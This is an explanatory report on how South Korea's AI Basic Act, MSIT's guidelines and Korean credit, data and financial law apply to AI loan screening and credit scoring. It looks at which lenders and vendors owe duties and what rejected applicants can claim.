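# How South Korea's Financial Services Commission fits its AI rules to the AI Basic Act

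## The AI Basic Act and the bodies that regulate finance

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a general law on artificial intelligence that took effect on 22 January 2026. Its full title names two aims, developing AI and giving people grounds to trust it, and some translators shorten it to "AI Framework Act". South Korea was the second jurisdiction to adopt such a law, after the European Union. Much of the Act promotes the AI industry, but a handful of articles put duties on businesses whose AI may seriously affect people's safety or rights. The Act lists screening loan applications as an example of such a use.

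The Financial Services Commission (FSC), which regulates South Korean lenders, had its own AI guidelines before the AI Basic Act. It first issued them in 2021 and fully revised them in June 2026 to fit the Act. A bank's credit-scoring model can therefore come under the Act, several financial and data laws, and the FSC's voluntary guidelines. A person whose loan application is judged by AI may be protected by some of these rules or by none.

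### Who regulates what

The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), not the FSC, administers the AI Basic Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act*, a table comparing the Korean law with the EU's, lists MSIT as the main governing body, which draws up a national AI plan every three years, designates a policy centre and operates a safety research institute. MSIT also holds the enforcement powers and investigates suspected breaches. A company that cannot tell whether the strictest duties apply to its system asks MSIT. The ministry is also responsible for growing the AI industry, and the US government's International Trade Administration describes the ministry's approach to the Act as "minimum regulation".

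Financial companies deal with three other bodies. The FSC (금융위원회) makes financial policy and rules. The Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) examines and supervises the companies that must follow them. The Financial Security Institute (FSI), a quasi-public body, sets and tests security standards for the sector. The three have published AI guidance jointly with the industry. The title page of the FSC's *금융분야 AI 개발‧활용 안내서* (2022), a guide to developing and using AI in finance, lists ten issuers, including all three bodies and the trade associations of the banks, insurers, investment firms and credit-finance companies.

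Two authorities can oversee the same credit model. MSIT may ask whether the business behind it gave notice that AI was involved. The FSS may examine how the bank runs the model, but as a financial supervisor, not as an enforcer of the AI Basic Act.

### How the Act came about

Members of the National Assembly introduced a first general AI bill in 2021, but it stalled. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, uncertainty around the April 2024 general election raised fears that the bill would disappear. Members of the new Assembly, which began its term in June 2024, introduced a series of separate bills. A subcommittee reviewed these and merged them into a single text in November 2024.

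The National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) lists them by sponsor: 12 from opposition members, five from the ruling party and two from both sides together. The Future of Privacy Forum counts 20 AI bills in the same months, but the law firm's figure is probably safer because its list gives names. The Assembly passed the merged bill on 26 December 2024, and the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025. Some English accounts mistakenly give the promulgation date, January 2025, as the date of passage.

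The Act left many details to secondary rules, which were meant to be written in the year before it took effect. MSIT published a draft Enforcement Decree, the presidential decree that fills in the details, and took comments from 12 November to 22 December 2025. On 21 January 2026, Yoo (2026) reported in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* that the Act would enter into force the next day alongside the decree and its sub-rules. MSIT's guidelines explain how the ministry interprets the Act and the decree.

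Acts of 1 October 2025 and 20 January 2026 have since amended the text, according to the official contents list from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026). Further changes took effect on 21 July 2026. According to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), they cover public bodies' consideration of AI products and support for people who are vulnerable where AI is concerned. More changes may follow, as 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between late June and early August 2026. One of them would add AI that assigns or manages workers to the high-impact category. None of the bills that 안 describes concerns lending.

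A separate law on credit AI looks unlikely for now. In November 2026 the government adopted a framework that relies first on the AI Basic Act and existing statutes, and reserves new AI laws for gaps such as defence and security (서울신문, *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비*, 2026).

### What "high-impact AI" means

Nearly everything the Act requires of a lender's software depends on whether the software counts as high-impact AI. Under Article 2(4), a system is high-impact if it operates in one of the areas on a statutory list and could significantly affect, or endanger, human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The list has ten named areas, including energy supply, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport and the assessment of school pupils, and a final item lets the government add others by decree.

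The seventh item includes credit. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the item as covering judgments or evaluations that significantly affect an individual's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments". The Future of Privacy Forum translates the examples as "employment and loan screening". The Korean terms are 채용 (hiring) and 대출 심사 (loan screening).

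The clause does not contain the phrase "credit evaluation" (신용평가), which comes from press reports and official descriptions of the Act. The phrase is also broader than the clause's wording, since credit bureaus evaluate many people who have not applied for a loan. The EU's AI Act does cover credit evaluation itself, though the lawyer 이 (2026) notes in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that the EU has postponed those rules until December 2027. A reader comparing the two laws could easily attribute the European wording to the Korean one.

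The difference may not matter much, because "such as" introduces examples, not a complete list. Still, a system that screens loan applications clearly falls within a named area. A company that sells credit scores but doesn't lend could dispute whether its scores are themselves "judgments or evaluations" with the required effect on a person's rights and obligations.

A system in a named area meets only the first condition. A refused loan rarely threatens anyone's life or physical safety, so whether a credit system meets the second will usually depend on how large an effect on fundamental rights counts as significant. Companies have found this hard to judge. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reports that MSIT's support desk for the Act had received 461 online queries by late September 2026, and that 117 of them, about a quarter, asked whether a system was high-impact. Only transparency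 drew more queries, with 212. Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the paper that the answer can vary with one's point of view, and argued that the test belongs in the statute or a binding decree, not in a ministry notice.

### The duties that follow

The Act places its duties on "AI business operators", but it is disputed whether that term covers a lender that builds an AI and uses it only in-house. Four articles matter for an operator whose system may be high-impact, and they are easiest to understand in the order a business would encounter them.

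Article 33 requires an operator to review whether its AI system is high-impact before offering the product or service. If the operator is unsure, it may ask MSIT for a formal confirmation. The operator therefore makes the initial judgment, and it has an interest in finding that the system is not high-impact.

If the answer is yes, Article 31 requires the operator to tell users in advance that the product or service runs on AI. The same duty applies to generative AI. The notice can be in the terms of service, in a manual or on a screen. 이 points out that there are exceptions for cases where the use of AI is already obvious and where the operator uses it only for internal work. The second exception could matter a great deal to loan applicants, because a bank's customers do not normally see its scoring model.

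Article 34 contains the heaviest obligations. The operator must have, and actually run:

- a risk management plan;
- a plan for explaining the system's results, as far as is technically possible, including the main criteria behind a result and an outline of the training data;
- measures to protect users;
- human management and supervision of the system;
- a file of documents showing what it has done for safety and reliability.

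The national AI committee under the president can add to this list. Article 34(3) lets some operators count equivalent steps taken under other laws as compliance.

The explanation plan is the most interesting of the five for someone refused a loan, but it is not a right to an explanation. The EU's AI Act gives individuals the right to a clear explanation, from the deployer of a high-risk system, of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. The Korean act requires the operator to set up a plan and carry it out. How much an applicant learns will depend on what the plan contains and whom the operator treats as its "user".

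A business that builds its service on another company's model needs information from that company before it can explain anything, but the developer currently has only to make an effort to supply it. 박 (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*, reported at the end of October that the Federation of Korean Industries, the country's main business lobby, wants to make this a firm obligation. In exchange, the federation would drop the requirement to publish compliance measures on a website or elsewhere, because it says much of the content is core technical information. This would help a bank that buys its scoring model, but applicants would lose a public document and gain nothing directly.

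Article 35 is the weakest of the four. It requires operators only to "endeavor" to carry out impact assessments, which examine beforehand how a system might affect people's fundamental rights. To encourage assessments, the Act provides that public agencies seeking high-impact AI are to give priority to products that have gone through one. This may well persuade companies that sell to the state, but a private lender with no government customers has little to gain from it.

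### Fines and the grace period

Under Article 40, MSIT can investigate suspected breaches, inspect premises and demand records. If it confirms a breach, it can issue a corrective order and, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), order a business to suspend a service that threatens safety. Article 43 sets the maximum fine at KRW 30 million, about US$21,000. Maximum fines under the EU's law range from €7.5 million to €35 million, or from 1% to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, depending on the violation.

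The grounds for a fine are perhaps more important than its size. MSIT can fine an operator for failing to give users advance notice, for failing to appoint a domestic representative where a foreign company needs one, and for refusing an inspection or disobeying an order. If an operator neglects its Article 34 duties, for example by having no explanation plan or poor human supervision, MSIT must first discover the breach, confirm it and order a correction. The operator risks a fine only if it ignores that order.

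None of this money reaches the applicant. 김 (2026) reports in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, thinks the Act does not deal adequately with relief and damages for people harmed by AI. Jeong also thinks lawmakers still need to work out how the Act connects with ordinary liability law and insurance.

Even the fines are mostly on hold for now. When the Ministry of Science and ICT released its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* in November 2025, it promised a grace period of at least one year for administrative fines. According to Yoo's report, by the time the Act took effect the grace period also covered fact-finding investigations. This is a large extension because corrective orders follow from confirmed breaches, so a ministry that is not investigating will seldom issue any. According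 to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*, investigations and fines are likely during the period only in exceptional circumstances.

*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critical commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes MSIT documents in which the ministry aims for an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also calls the grace period "multi-year", but MSIT has publicly committed only to at least one year, with no upper limit.

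Counted from 22 January 2026, the period cannot end before 22 January 2027. At the end of October 2026, 박 still gave no end date, saying only that it would last at least a year.

The rules that operators would need by then are also unfinished. MSIT published a draft notice on the duties of high-impact operators in March 2026 but had not issued the final version by late October. It is also revising its guidelines on which systems are high-impact and what their operators must do. 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026) gives January 2027 as the target and mid-2027 as the latest date. If the ministry lifts the grace period at the first opportunity and the revision is delayed, lenders could face fines for some months under criteria that MSIT is already rewriting. An extension would avoid that, but loan applicants would wait longer for anyone to enforce the Act on their behalf.

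## When a loan-screening system is high-impact, and who is bound

A bank risks enforcement only if its loan-screening system is high-impact and the bank counts as an "AI business operator". MSIT's guidance on high-impact systems seems to cover a fair amount of credit AI, but its guidance on operators seems to exclude the banks that use such AI.

### The two-step test for credit

MSIT's High-Impact AI Determination Guideline turns the two conditions in Article 2(4) into two steps. Step 1 is to check whether the system falls within a listed area, and Step 2 is to assess how significant its effect or danger is.

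Loan screening is named in the list of areas, so it passes Step 1 whatever industry the company is in. The lawyer 이 gives the example of a car-parts maker that falls under the hiring area because it uses AI to select job applicants. By the same logic, a shopping platform that screens its customers for loans would be in a listed area even though it isn't a bank. A system that screens only companies might not be, since the clause covers the rights and obligations of "an individual".

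Step 2 is harder. *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, explains that under the draft guideline, a company should weigh how essential the right or interest at stake is and how far the AI raises the risk to it. Numerical indicators can help, but the company shouldn't rely on them entirely. It should also consider the system's positive effects and whether society accepts such a use. This gives lenders plenty of room to argue. A bank could say, for example, that its model approves people with short credit histories whom its old scorecard would have refused.

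이 lists more concrete factors: how widespread and serious the risk is, how often harm occurs, what happens if the system malfunctions, and how much a person actually intervenes.

MSIT issued the final guideline on high-impact AI on 22 January 2026 and adopted a revised version a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released revised high-impact AI decision guidelines* (2026). Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, summarises the first version in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026). Park lists only "fully automated hiring" for hiring, and "certain types of loan review significantly affected by AI" for credit. On this wording, a loan system can be high-impact even if an employee takes part in the decision, but a hiring system apparently can't. The words "certain types" suggest that some loan review is not high-impact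 even when AI significantly affects it.

Park also concludes that the guideline largely excludes uses that keep a human in the loop, a conclusion that doesn't fit the loan entry very well. Perhaps MSIT treats human review as decisive for hiring but as only one factor for loans. The revision due in 2027 may change this.

### When an employee makes the final decision

이 doubts that a bank could avoid high-impact status just by having an employee sign off on every loan decision, and compares two hiring tools. One corrects typing errors in CVs and merely helps the person reading them. The other scores and ranks the applicants, and in practice determines who is rejected. If the recruiter simply adopts the ranking, a human name on the approval form is weak evidence that the AI's influence was minor. If the employee can only press "approve", the process may even make things worse for the company,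 because it leaves a record that the review was a formality.

The comparison applies fairly well to credit. Software that checks whether an applicant has attached every payslip is probably not high-impact. A model that scores applicants and rejects everyone below a cutoff probably is, even if a person signs the rejection letter. In October 2026, 이데일리 reported a similar proposal for mortgages. It would limit AI according to its actual effect on the lending decision and would not treat a person's final approval as sufficient.

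It is much less clear how to treat a score that an employee only consults. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, told a seminar in November 2026 that one would have to find out how much the score influenced the result, and that the criteria for this need to be clearer, as 김 reports. Agreement between the employee and the model proves little. Suppose loan officers follow the model's recommendation in 990 of 1,000 cases. They may be approving whatever it recommends, or they may be reading each file carefully and usually reaching the same view. A bank could test this by giving officers a sample of files with the score hidden. If their decisions changed a lot, the score would be the main influence on them.

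An operator that decides its system is not high-impact should keep its reasons on file because, as 이 points out, a company without records cannot prove that it carried out the advance review. An operator that wants MSIT's confirmation applies online, with an outline of the product and its training data. MSIT takes a considerable time to reply and can extend that period. The ministry's support desk gives free advice more quickly but does not decide whether a system is high-impact.

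### Insurance and automated investing

Other financial uses of AI may fall under the same open-ended item as loan screening. 이 thinks insurance underwriting, in which an insurer decides whether to accept a customer, could qualify. According to 김, Kang considers it uncertain whether the item also covers setting insurance premiums or trading shares automatically for customers, both of which can affect people seriously. Kang wants the law to specify the tasks it covers so that companies can predict whether their services are high-impact, but does not propose classifying all such services that way.

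Underwriting looks closest to lending, because the insurer evaluates a person and may refuse a contract. Pricing is a little further away, though a high enough premium has much the same effect as a refusal. Automated investing is the hardest to fit into the clause, which is about judgments that affect an individual's rights and obligations. The customer can lose a lot of money, but the AI evaluates shares rather than the customer.

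Companies don't have to wait for an answer. Kang says some are considering a separate "medium-risk" group for services that aren't high-impact but could still harm consumers.

### Operators, users and affected people

A bank that is not an AI business operator has no duty under the Act even to ask whether its loan model is high-impact.

Article 2(7) defines two kinds of operator. A developer develops AI and provides it to others. A "use operator" provides products or services using AI that a developer has provided. One company can be both. Article 2(8) defines a user as someone who receives an AI product or service. An affected person is someone judged with the help of AI, such as a loan applicant, whether or not they receive an AI service.

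At first sight, a bank that buys a scoring model and lends with it is a use operator, since it provides a service (lending) using a developer's AI. Park writes that people had generally understood the term in this way, as the Korean equivalent of a "deployer" in the EU's AI Act, meaning a business that puts an AI system to use in its own work. MSIT reads the definition differently. In its determination guideline, a use operator is a business that delivers a product with an AI function to users, or offers them a service in which they use AI. The guideline excludes two groups:

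- businesses that use AI internally to develop products or services they need for their own operations;
- businesses that sell the outcome of using AI as their product or service.

Park illustrates the result with hiring software. Company A develops the software, company B resells it, company C uses it to recruit, and D applies for a job at C. Under the EU's law, A and C must both protect D. On MSIT's reading, A and B are operators who must protect C, the user. D is an affected person, and nobody owes D any of the Act's main duties except the weakly worded one to assess effects on people's fundamental rights.

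### Three ways to score a loan applicant

The table applies MSIT's reading to three arrangements, assuming the system in each would otherwise count as high-impact. All the results are inferences from the ministry's general definitions and Park's hiring example.

| Arrangement | Who owes duties | Who must receive notice | What the applicant gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor sells a scoring system to a bank | The vendor, and any reseller | The bank | Nothing directly |
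| A bank builds its own system | Probably nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| A credit bureau sells AI-made scores | Probably nobody | Nobody | Nothing |

A vendor that sells a scoring system to a bank must meet the Act's duties, which include telling the bank that the system runs on AI.

Explanations have the same problem. According to Park, MSIT's guideline on operators' duties requires the developer to prepare the grounds for the AI's results and an overview of the training data, while the use operator decides what the explanation plan contains and carries it out. Bae, Kim & Lee describes a similar division in the draft notice on operators' duties, with explanations going to "end-users". A vendor that both develops and sells the system would have to perform both roles for its user, the bank. The bank could pass the explanation on to a rejected applicant, but on MSIT's reading the Act doesn't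 oblige it to.

The applicant may still benefit indirectly. MSIT's guideline on duties separates users whom the AI affects directly from users whom it doesn't, and a bank that buys a scoring model seems to belong to the second group. For this group, the guideline recommends that operators design user protection with affected people in mind and collect those people's opinions every quarter or half-year. Park objects that these recommendations have no basis in the statute and that developers often have no contact with the people concerned.

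According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), operators must publish their compliance measures, including the main points of their risk, explanation and user protection plans, though they may leave out trade secrets. A loan applicant could read this information but would first have to know which vendor the bank used.

**A bank builds its own system.** This is the gap that Kang described in November 2026. The bank provides its customers with loans and uses the AI only internally, so it can argue that it does not "provide" AI and is not a developer. A literal reader could add that it isn't a use operator either, because no outside developer has provided it with anything. As 김 reports, Kang thinks this result would be out of touch with reality, since the bank would be using AI for one of the purposes the Act names. Kang argued that a bank could use the wording to claim it is exempt,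 not that banks are exempt, and that the scope and duties should be made clear enough to prevent this.

Two law firms' readings give some reason to think that the bank would be bound. Shin & Kim classes a company that develops generative AI itself and "provides loan screening services" as both a developer and a deployer of high-impact AI. This contradicts MSIT's reading if it includes a bank screening its own applicants, but the phrase could also mean a company that screens applicants for lenders, like the vendor above. *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, by the US law firm ZwillGen, describes a narrower exclusion than MSIT's, for internal use in "experimentation, testing or reference". A model that decides real applications is hardly an experiment or a test, though a score that an employee only consults could perhaps count as "reference".

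If the bank were an operator, the applicant would have a good claim to be its user, and the bank would have to set up an explanation plan with applicants in mind. It still might not have to tell them about the AI, because it would surely rely on the exception that waives advance notice for purely internal work. That exception is also weak evidence against MSIT's reading, since there would be less need for it if internal use already put a business outside the Act.

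A credit bureau collects data on borrowers and sells assessments of them to lenders. If it runs an AI model itself and sends the bank only a score, it is selling the outcome of using AI, which MSIT's second exclusion appears to cover. In that case, neither the bureau nor the bank that buys the score owes anything under the Act. If the bureau instead gives the bank access to software that the bank's staff operate, the bureau looks like an operator, even though the applicant's score could be identical.

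Credit bureaus do answer to the financial authorities for their models. The FSC (2023) introduced a verification system that examines how they manage credit data and whether they chose their algorithms reasonably. A newer rating scheme for small businesses includes explanations, but these are meant for credit bureaus and financial companies. According to *An AI-based Credit Rating Framework Focused on the Needs of Small Businesses* (FSC, 2026), the agency that will supply the ratings plans to explain the key factors behind each one from the second half of 2026.

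MSIT's reading could also influence how banks obtain their models. If a bank buys a scoring system, the vendor has duties to the bank and presumably charges for the cost of meeting them. A bank that builds the same system, or buys finished scores, avoids that cost. Influencing banks' choices in this way would be an odd result for a law on trustworthy AI, though it is unlikely to affect many decisions while MSIT is barely enforcing the Act.

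### The dispute over whom the Act should protect

Park argues that MSIT has turned a law about the dangers of AI into something closer to utility regulation. It makes sense for a regulator to protect a telephone company's customers, including businesses, because the company may have great power over them. AI vendors seldom have such power over a bank or a hospital, which can protect itself by contract. The people who need protection are those the AI judges, who have no contract with the vendor. Park compares this with environmental law, which protects everyone pollution may harm, whether or not they bought the polluter's product.

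Park also thinks MSIT has given the duties to the wrong companies. In its guideline, MSIT expects developers to monitor systems in use, build in a way to shut them down, check them regularly and collect feedback. But a vendor usually cannot see how a bank applies its scores or when a loan officer overrides them. For AI that affects people's rights, Park would make the deployer responsible for human oversight, because it makes the final decision. This seems right for lending. The bank is best placed to help an applicant because it sets the cutoff, holds the applicant's file and can reverse a mistake.

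Park generally prefers rules for particular uses of AI, and thinks that broad AI laws tend to overregulate and duplicate existing law. But Park criticizes MSIT for narrowing the Act by leaving out deployers, when it could have kept the roles of vendor, deployer and affected person distinct.

Kang's more practical concern is that applicants who don't know an AI assessed them can't challenge the result or ask for a remedy. A test based on whether the company used the AI internally or supplied it to someone else therefore leaves out the people the decision affects.

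Civil-society groups made related objections before the Act took effect. APC (2025), a report on AI in Korea from the Association for Progressive Communications and the Korean group Jinbonet, lists several controversies, including the narrow scope of the high-impact rules, weak penalties, and inadequate rights and remedies for affected people. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* quotes Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, complaining that the Act bans no AI practices, unlike the EU's law. Loan applicants would gain little from bans on the practices Oh names, such as facial recognition in public spaces, and much more from remedies.

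MSIT mainly defends the rules as meant for future risks. Park reports that the ministry expects few current uses to count as high-impact, apart from cars that drive themselves without human help in at least some conditions (Level 4 and above). MSIT also worried that treating every deployer as an operator would burden companies across the economy, and the government has said it will put promotion of AI ahead of regulation. The concern about burden is reasonable because many companies now use AI, but it is weaker for the high-impact duties, which would apply to deployers only in the listed areas.

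The appeal to future risks is less convincing for credit than for cars. The FSC was already setting up checks on AI credit-scoring models in 2023, and 이데일리 reported in October 2026 that financial companies' use of AI had spread to loan screening. MSIT could more plausibly argue that a second set of duties would be wasteful because banks already answer to financial regulators. It accepted this kind of argument for some other sectors. According to Park, the Enforcement Decree exempts makers of digital medical products and self-driving cars, among others, from some or all of the operator duties if they comply with their own sector's laws. Park's list of exemptions does not include lending.

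When the FSC (2026) presented its revised voluntary guidelines in June, it said that companies using high-impact AI should follow the Act's own rules. But if MSIT's reading is correct, none of those rules might apply to a bank that screens loans with its own model.

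## Where the Act overlaps with financial and data law

The Credit Information Act gave South Korean loan applicants the right to demand an explanation of an automated credit decision more than five years before the AI Basic Act took effect. It binds lenders directly, so a bank must provide an explanation even if MSIT is right that the bank is not an AI business operator. But the right only covers evaluations that a computer carries out alone, and it is much more useful for challenging wrong data than a bad model.

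### The right to an explanation

Article 36-2 of the *Credit Information Use and Protection Act* (2020) lets individuals ask a credit bureau, or any lender covered by the law's decree, whether it used an automated evaluation to produce a credit score or to decide whether to lend and on what terms. If it did, they can ask for the result, the key criteria and an overview of the "basic information", meaning the data used in the evaluation.

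The applicant can also submit information that helps their case, ask the company to correct or delete wrong or outdated data, and ask for a new calculation. *기초정보 정정ㆍ삭제 및 자동화평가 재산출 요청*, a customer form from the credit card company BC Card, lists a record of paying health insurance premiums on time as helpful information. If the wrong data came from another financial company through a credit bureau, the customer must ask that company to fix it.

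Under the statute, companies can refuse a request if granting it would make the transaction difficult to set up or continue, which is a rather vague standard. BC카드's form for requesting an explanation (*자동화평가 결과에 대한 설명요구서*) adds two grounds for refusal, which are asking for an untrue correction and using these rights three or more times over the same transaction.

For some years the right was also inconvenient to use. It dates from 5 August 2020, but the three personal credit bureaus began taking requests online only in April 2023, according to Asia Economy's *'Personal Credit Evaluation Response' Available on Credit Rating Agencies' Apps and Websites*. Before that, applicants had to use channels such as fax. In January 2023 the FSS announced that loan product guides would start telling borrowers about the right, according to Bu's *Exercise Your Right to Respond to Personal Credit Evaluation*.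 A February 2024 contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI) shows Article 36-2 still in the statute.

Suppose a bank's model rejects a freelance translator's application. If the model counted a debt that the translator repaid last year, Article 36-2 works well because the translator can ask for the basic information, find the error, have it corrected and get a new score. If all the data is right but the model undervalues irregular income, a recalculation will produce the same result. The translator can add favourable information, but Article 36-2 doesn't require the bank to change the model or have a person review the file.

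The right has one advantage over the AI Basic Act because it doesn't depend on whether the software is "AI". In the first half of 2025, the 개인신용평가체계 검증위원회 (2025), a committee that verifies credit-scoring models, examined AI models from KB Kookmin Card and Shinhan Card. It also examined logistic models, a much older statistical method, from the bureaus NICE and Korea Credit Bureau. A company could argue that a logistic model isn't AI, but that wouldn't help it under the Credit Information Act, where the only test is whether computers did the evaluation without employees.

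### When an employee takes part

Article 2(14) of the Credit Information Act defines an automated evaluation as one in which the company's employees do not intervene. Under MSIT's guideline, a loan review can be high-impact if AI significantly affects it, even when an employee is involved. An employee's involvement could therefore remove the applicant's right to an explanation under credit law, even though the system would still be high-impact under the AI Basic Act.

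How often this happens depends on what counts as the evaluation. Suppose a model calculates a score by itself, and a loan officer reads it and refuses the loan. The officer took part in the lending decision but not in the scoring, and Article 36-2 lists the two separately, so the applicant should be able to have at least the score explained. The bank might reply that the officer's reading was part of the evaluation. If that argument succeeded, banks could avoid the duty to explain by adding an officer's signature, the same formality that 이 warns companies not to rely on under the AI Basic Act.

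Some rights apply even when a person clearly made the evaluation. Under Article 36, a lender that refuses someone because of information from a credit bureau or registry must identify that information if asked. The applicant then has 60 days to ask the bureau or registry to verify it. Article 38 lets people see and correct their credit information. Anyone who disagrees with the company's response can complain to the FSC, which can have the FSS examine the complaint and can order a correction. The AI Basic Act does not offer applicants this kind of appeal to a regulator, but the appeal concerns the accuracy of the data, not the quality of the bank's judgment.

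### Personal data law

The Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) has contained similar rights since 15 March 2024, according to 법무법인 화우's *개인정보위, 「자동화된 결정에 대한 조치 기준」 행정예고* (2024). Article 37-2 covers decisions that completely automated systems, including AI systems, make by processing personal information. The person affected can ask for an explanation, and can object if the decision significantly affects their rights or duties. Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* also lists a right to request human review.

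According to the English text in Prighter's *Rights of Data Subjects for Automated Decision*, the right to object does not cover decisions made under three of the legal grounds for using personal data in PIPA's Article 15: consent, a legal requirement, and the making or performance of a contract. A lender will nearly always have one of these grounds, so loan applicants can seldom use PIPA to reject an automated decision.

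Baker McKenzie concludes that Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act takes precedence for credit evaluations made without employee involvement. This follows from Article 3-2 of that Act, which applies PIPA to the protection of personal information unless the Credit Information Act provides otherwise.

Applicants may lose PIPA's right to human review if Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act applies instead, because Article 36-2 doesn't include that right. A lender would argue that Article 36-2 is a complete set of rules for automated credit decisions and replaces PIPA's. An applicant could answer that the Credit Information Act doesn't "provide otherwise" on a subject it never mentions, so PIPA's right to review still applies. The applicant's reading seems closer to the wording of Article 3-2. PIPA would apply in any case to a lender that the decree under Article 36-2 doesn't cover.

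### Consumer protection and internal controls

The Financial Consumer Protection Act, in force since March 2021, mostly concerns the sale of financial products. Under Article 19, a lender must explain a loan's important terms, such as its interest rate and fees, but not the model that set the rate. Article 15 may be more useful to applicants. It forbids financial companies to discriminate in contract terms, without good reason, on grounds such as sex, education, disability or social status. An applicant could rely on it if a lender's model set a worse rate on one of these grounds. Someone who is refused a loan has a harder case, because Article 15 covers the terms on which a company concludes a contract.

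Proving discrimination would also be difficult without access to the model. In *인공지능(AI) 기반 신용평가 시스템(CSS) 규제 방향 연구*, 장 studied people with short financial histories. Lenders increasingly assess them with non-financial data, which can widen access to credit, but 장 warns that it can also invade privacy and discriminate unfairly. 장 wants stronger anti-discrimination and data protection law, better remedies and a larger role for human loan reviewers.

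The Act on Corporate Governance of Financial Companies requires lenders to have internal control and risk management standards. Amendments that took effect in July 2024 also require them to draw up a "responsibility map" (책무구조도) that assigns areas of responsibility to named executives. If a scoring model fails badly, the FSS can ask the executive responsible for lending what they did to prevent it. But the executive answers to the supervisor, and the rules were written for financial companies' risks in general and contain nothing specific to AI.

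### The duties side by side

The table compares what each body of law requires, assuming that the bank is an AI business operator and its system is high-impact.

| Duty | AI Basic Act | Credit and data law | Consumer and governance law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell users in advance that the service runs on AI | Say whether the evaluation was automated, if the applicant asks | Explain the loan's terms |
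| Explanation | Run a plan for explaining results, main criteria and training data | Explain the result, key criteria and input data on request | Nothing on the model |
| Contesting a result | No individual right | Correct data, add information, request a new calculation | Dispute mediation at the FSS |
| Human oversight | People must manage and supervise the system | Human review under PIPA, if it applies | Executives answer for controls in their area |
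| Risk management | A plan for the AI system | Mainly data accuracy and security | General standards for the whole company |
| Records | A file on safety and reliability measures | Tell people how the company used their credit information | Keep business records, which consumers can see in a dispute |

The AI Basic Act and the Credit Information Act overlap most in their rules on explanation, since both cover the result and its main criteria. But the AI Basic Act also covers the model's training data, while the Credit Information Act covers the applicant's own data. Applicants will usually find their own data more helpful, because it may contain a mistake they can fix. The training data would matter more to someone who suspected that the model had learned from past discrimination.

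The two laws correspond less closely on oversight, risk management and records. A bank's general risk standards could cover its scoring model, and many banks would probably use one set of documents for both laws. But a bank could have an acceptable responsibility map and still have no plan for supervising a particular AI system.

### How the AI Basic Act handles overlap

Under Article 5 of the AI Basic Act, the Act governs AI except where another law has special provisions. The article also requires new or amended laws on AI to be consistent with the Act's purpose.

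A bank could argue that Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act is such a special provision and replaces the AI Basic Act's duty to explain. This argument is plausible for a fully automated decision. It is much weaker for a loan that an employee helped to decide, because Article 36-2 does not cover such loans, and weaker still for the duties of human supervision or risk planning.

Article 34(3) is also evidence against reading Article 5 too broadly. It treats an operator as having met its high-impact duties if it has taken equivalent measures under other laws, as set out in the Enforcement Decree. This clause would be largely unnecessary if every similar rule in other laws already displaced the Act.

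Article 27(5) and Schedule 1 of the decree apply this to digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and autonomous ships. Finance is not among them, as Park's list of exemptions suggested. A bank that is an operator therefore appears unable to automatically count compliance with financial law as compliance with Article 34. It could reuse the same documents, but MSIT could still ask whether they meet the Act's requirements.

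Adding financial law to Schedule 1 would be of limited use because it would mainly help banks, which MSIT's reading already seems to exempt. On that reading, the operator is usually the vendor of a scoring system, and a software vendor has generally not carried out a bank's duties under credit or governance law. The change could also hurt applicants if it were too broad. If Article 36-2 counted as equivalent to the whole explanation duty, a bank would owe no explanation under either law when an employee took part in the evaluation.

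### Do banks face double regulation?

If the Ministry of Science and ICT's reading is correct, most banks do not currently have to explain the same model twice, once under the AI Basic Act and again under financial law. A vendor owes the Act's duties to the bank, and the bank owes the duties in credit and consumer law to the applicant. The vendor and the bank may therefore each have to prepare one explanation of the same model.

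Businesses still worry that AI used only inside a company faces the same regulation as AI services for outside customers, a complaint from the Federation of Korean Industries that 박 reported at the end of October 2026. This is odd, given how much internal use MSIT's guideline excludes. Perhaps companies don't want to depend on a guideline that the ministry is already revising. 이 is also more cautious than MSIT, saying only that a company doesn't become an operator just because its staff summarise internal documents with generative AI. That leaves open whether other internal uses could make it one.

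The complaint about duplication would be stronger if lawmakers or courts decided that banks are operators under the Act. A bank would then have to explain its main criteria under two laws and show two authorities how it manages risk. But the duties to give advance notice and provide information about training data would be new, so the duplication would be only partial.

### Does financial law fill the gap?

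On MSIT's reading, the AI Basic Act gives a loan applicant nothing directly when a lender issues a fully automated refusal, whether the lender bought the model, built it or paid a bureau for the score. Financial law fills an important part of this gap, because a lender covered by Article 36-2 must explain the refusal in all three cases.

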